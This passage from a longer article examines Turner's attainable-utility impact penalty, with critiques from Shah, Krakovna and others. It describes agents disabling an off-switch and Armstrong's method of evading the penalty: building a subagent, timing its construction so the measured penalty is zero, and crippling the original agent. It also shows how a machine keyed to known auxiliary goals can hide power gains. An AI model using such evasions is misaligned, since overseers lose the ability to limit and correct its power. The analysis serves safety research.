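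Turner then made three changes to the penalty. One was to remove the reward for the current step and compare only the attainable utilities of the states that follow. The Q-value includes that reward, so the agent had been penalized for collecting ordinary reward as well as for gaining power. The agent can now collect any amount of reward on the current step without penalty, provided that it ends up no better placed for the future. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if taking the largest immediate reward is safe.

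The scale also had to change, because dividing by $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$ makes the penalty smaller as the agent becomes more powerful. Turner thought an agent might go from 50 to 90 per cent of its maximum attainable utility by being more useful and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 90 to 99 per cent would probably involve taking power from people. The new scale is $V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)$, the amount the agent loses by doing nothing for one step, and if this is zero, the agent should do nothing.

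Finally, Turner stopped penalising losses. A cautious agent often passes up chances to become better at earning its reward, and an agent that collects a one-off reward has less left to collect. Neither is a reason for a penalty. The result is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s'_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s'_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $s'_a$ and $s'_\varnothing$ are the next states after acting and after doing nothing.

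One commenter argued that the scale creates a new loophole. If an action improves the agent's position by 10 and the best available action beats doing nothing by 20, the penalty is half of $\lambda$. If the best available action beats doing nothing by 1,000, the penalty for the same improvement is only a hundredth of $\lambda$. The agent therefore has an incentive to arrange for an even more valuable action to be available when it gains power. Turner replied that keeping rewards between 0 and 1 should limit the problem, and that experiments could test for such incentives.

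#### One test in a gridworld

Turner tested the final, own-reward version in Correction, the off-switch gridworld. Its agent disables the switch only for $\lambda$ up to 0.125, while the agent in the earlier version, with random goals and a one-step comparison, does so for any $\lambda$ up to 1.

The thresholds have different causes. The earlier agent receives almost no penalty for disabling the switch and is deterred only by the loss of its auxiliary goals when it finishes the level. The own-reward agent receives no penalty for finishing, but it is penalized for following the best route there. When the best available action earns no immediate reward, the fraction in the formula equals $1/\gamma$, so each such step adds a penalty of about $\lambda$. A threshold of one-eighth would fit a route with about eight of these steps and a reward of 1 at the end. If that is the explanation, a hundred-step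 route to the same reward would have a threshold near 0.01, even without an off-switch on the way.

The test shows that the new penalty, at a lower weight, can stop an agent from resisting shutdown. It can't show whether the agent would still do useful work, because in Correction the right behaviour is to do nothing. Krakovna considered this single environment far from sufficient. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* and Nayebi keep the auxiliary goals separate from the task. Nayebi's examples are keeping the power supply intact and staying in states from which shutdown is possible.

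### Whether an optimal agent can become more able

Shah raised a problem with the idea itself. On Turner's account, an event affects an agent by changing how much the agent expects to be able to achieve. But a perfectly optimal agent in a deterministic world already knows everything its plan will bring about. If it will seize a factory tomorrow, its attainable utility today already includes the factory. Its expectations never change while it follows the plan, so it never becomes "more able" by this definition.

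The equation still produces a penalty because it compares the agent's plan with a worse one, in which the agent wastes a step and then acts optimally. Shah didn't think this was a good measure of power. Separate auxiliary goals avoid the difficulty because the agent isn't following the best policy for any of them, so its ability to achieve them can change even when it foresees everything. Shah thought they were a good proxy for power, though one an agent could game, and that the own-reward version lacked this advantage.

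Turner replied that the idea concerned power as people ordinarily understand it. An agent that acquires a lot of money has gained power in that sense, because even someone of roughly human intelligence could use the opportunities it brings. Shah answered that by this standard "be nice" and "do what I mean" are also solutions to alignment, since nobody has formalised those either. He acknowledged that power might be easier to define without referring to people. Turner was defending the concept, which he thought was only mild evidence that an implementation would work for a superintelligent agent.

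Shah also applied the equation to a simple case, where the world is deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Every step along the best path then has the same penalty, $\lambda/\gamma$. Shah concluded that the total penalty is infinite, but that comes from adding up the penalties without discounting them. With $\gamma = 0.996$, the discounted penalty totals about $251\lambda$, while the discounted reward totals at most 250 if the agent can earn no more than 1 per step. Shah's objection still holds after this correction, because the penalty doesn't depend on how much power the agent gains.

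Suppose instead that the scale is constant, that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was, and that the agent never makes its position worse. The penalties then largely cancel from one step to the next, and the agent behaves as if its reward in each later state were

$$R(s) - \lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V_R(s)$$

The agent loses reward in proportion to how good its current state is for its task. Shah thought this was more like satisficing (settling for a good enough result) than measuring power. The formula is also nearly the opposite of the delayed game, where an agent adds the attainable utility of its hypotheses to its reward, because the own-reward agent subtracts the attainable utility of its only hypothesis.

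### Doing a task without getting better at it

Shah also asked what it could mean to optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Any action that doesn't pay off immediately helps only by improving the agent's later prospects. An agent that avoided all such actions would be too short-sighted to be useful.

Turner answered with the example of a factory manager whose boss wants plenty of paperclips this month but will fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also distinguished making ten paperclips a day from making ten a day while controlling a conglomerate that could make millions. Both plans produce the same output, but only the second involves gaining power.

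Shah thought the factory example worked only because people already understand what capacity and upgrades are. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. He also asked how an agent could cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and did not answer them, but he still felt there was a natural concept behind the example.

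Another commenter described an agent that can either receive a reward of 1 per step indefinitely or take several steps without reward towards a larger one. Even if this preparation were specific to the task and involved no extra resources, the own-reward penalty would count it as a gain in ability, so the agent might keep choosing the reward of 1. Turner accepted that the own-reward version probably wasn't quite right.

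#### Krakovna's three plans

Krakovna suspected that if the primary reward were set against a penalty on the same reward, the agent would just optimise when $\lambda$ was small and do nothing when it was large. She proposed an environment with three plans: put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. A useful method should lead to the first plan, not just switch from the second to the third as $\lambda$ rises.

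A made-up example shows when her suspicion is right. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.1, placing only the strawberry is worth 0.6, and placing it and taking over is worth 0.65. The agent chooses once, there is no discounting, and Turner's final formula applies to that choice. If all the reward arrives later, the formula treats both strawberry plans as gains in ability. If 0.5 of the reward arrives as soon as the agent places the strawberry, the formula does not penalize that part.

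| Penalty weight | All reward arrives later | 0.5 arrives immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | Strawberry and takeover | Strawberry and takeover |
| Above 0.55 | Nothing | Strawberry alone |

The penalty in the left-hand column is proportional to the gain the agent is pursuing, so the largest gain is best until $\lambda$ reaches 0.55, and no gain is worthwhile after that. The modest plan is never the best choice. Ignoring immediate reward solves the problem only for tasks that give reward as soon as the agent acts, and most tasks worth giving to an advanced agent require preparation.

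This also makes it risky to start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner argued that this procedure avoids catastrophe if catastrophic plans have much larger penalties than reasonable ones, perhaps ten times as large. Naiff and Goel point out that the procedure relies on a smooth transition from safe but ineffective behaviour to effective but harmful behaviour, with a usable range in between. The left-hand column has no such range. They add that designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers do not.

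Krakovna also objected that the own-reward version cannot prevent ordinary side effects, even in principle. Turner agreed that it was wildly inappropriate for environments such as SafeLife, but remained slightly more optimistic about using it for superintelligent agents.

### Building a helper

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong found a way around the penalty that does not depend on which auxiliary goal the penalty uses. The penalty measures what the agent itself could do, so the agent can build a second agent, called a subagent, and let the subagent gain the power.

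In Armstrong's (2020) *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a robot must press a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain squares that permanently allow any robot to teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. The auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot's ability to achieve this goal depends on its distance from the nearest alcove. With a heavy enough penalty, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from an alcove, so the penalty has so far kept it from becoming powerful.

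Now suppose the robot can build a second robot from materials nearby. This doesn't change its ability to reach the red button, because its fastest route is still to walk to an alcove itself. Once the second robot is running, the first does nothing forever, which never incurs a penalty. The second robot walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. If the penalty applies only to gains, the second robot can also take the first one apart.

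More generally, the first agent programs the subagent to serve the primary reward unless the first agent begins to pursue an auxiliary goal. In that case, the subagent should help or hinder it just enough to keep the first agent's success at the expected level. The subagent works like Turner's survival-limiting machine, except that it chooses its own actions.

Naiff and Goel conclude that subagents can defeat limits on gaining ability but not limits on losing it. An agent required to keep an ability must keep it however many helpers it builds. But power gained through a helper can also undermine limits on losing ability, because a sufficiently powerful agent can cause great damage while keeping all its abilities. A helper gets around limits on gaining ability only if it is outside the first agent's control. If the robot could order its helper to step on the red button, the helper's abilities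 would count as the robot's own. The helper could also be a person whom the agent persuades to act for it.

Armstrong thought that subagents were an especially clear case of a wider problem. An agent can restrict its own future actions, which turns a rule against *being able* to do something into a much weaker rule against doing it. In one of his examples, a robot that has made itself unable to turn can walk straight past a forbidden button because it is never able to step onto it.

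#### Whether the own-reward version escapes

Turner hoped that using the agent's own reward would remove the incentive to build a subagent. To keep the penalty at zero, the subagent would have to stop the first agent from getting any better at earning $R$, which seems to defeat the purpose of building it. Armstrong replied that the reward may depend on the state of the world and not on who brought it about. In that case, the subagent can cripple the first agent until each of its actions is exactly as good as doing nothing, and then maximise $R$ itself.

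The first agent could still incur a penalty while it is building the subagent. Armstrong, developing an objection from another commenter, avoids this by timing when the subagent starts maximising $R$. Suppose that construction takes $N$ turns. If the subagent is finished on time, it is programmed to restrain the first agent for one turn and then start maximising $R$. If it is finished a turn late, it starts maximising immediately. The maximising begins on the same turn in both cases, so continuing to build is worth exactly as much as pausing for a turn. The penalty compares only those two options, so it is zero.

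Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's general point and came to think it somewhat more likely than not that there was no clean solution. He did not consider the problem fatal, because people had announced many fatal problems with AUP before and most had turned out to be fixable. Armstrong replied that people had also declared many impact measures sound, only for others to break them. In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner wrote that the remaining problem was that an agent can make "our formal measurement of its power stop tracking the actual powers" it has.

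At the end of his 2020 series, Turner gave a 65 per cent probability that, for superhuman agents, penalising an agent's ability to achieve its own goal is better than penalising its ability to achieve other goals. He gave only a 25 per cent probability that a simple formula exists that prevents catastrophe. On AXRP in 2021, he leaned towards thinking that there was no clean way, within utility maximisation, to stop an agent from wanting power. He still saw some chance of finding a measure that penalised an agent for very large gains in its ability to achieve its main goal, but not for making widgets.

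### What a finite sample leaves unprotected

The subagent argument is at least as damaging to the idea that auxiliary goals stand in for an unknown true objective. Suppose the agent in the running example has thirty random auxiliary goals, none of which is the true one. It expands and builds a machine that confines it to A and B whenever it pursues one of the thirty. None of their attainable utilities changes, so the penalty is zero. But if the true objective values A at 0.3, B at 0.6, C at 0.9 and D at 0.2, the agent's ability to achieve it has risen from 0.6 to 0.9.

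The agent could also hide a loss in the same way, by closing off everything except A, with a machine that reopens B only when the agent pursues one of the thirty goals. The penalty is again zero, but the agent's ability to achieve the true objective has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. The hypothesis reading holds only if the penalty prevents this loss.

If the true objective were in the sample, the penalty would provide some protection. With $N$ goals, the change for any one of them is at most $N$ times the average change, so an average of 0.01 across thirty goals limits each change to 0.3. This limit does not apply to an objective outside the sample.

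Thirty random goals would all miss an ordinary expansion only about once in a billion times, if the expansion is unrelated to which goals the designer drew. But an agent that knows its auxiliary goals can design a plan around them. Drawing more goals makes such a plan harder to find, though a more capable agent is also better at finding one.

An agent that was really uncertain about its objective would have no reason to build these machines. In the delayed game, it expects people to announce which of its hypotheses is the true objective, and it will then have to pursue that objective. A machine that held the agent back whenever it did this would lower the agent's expected reward. The AUP agent never expects to pursue its auxiliary goals, so it loses nothing by sabotaging its own attempts to achieve them.
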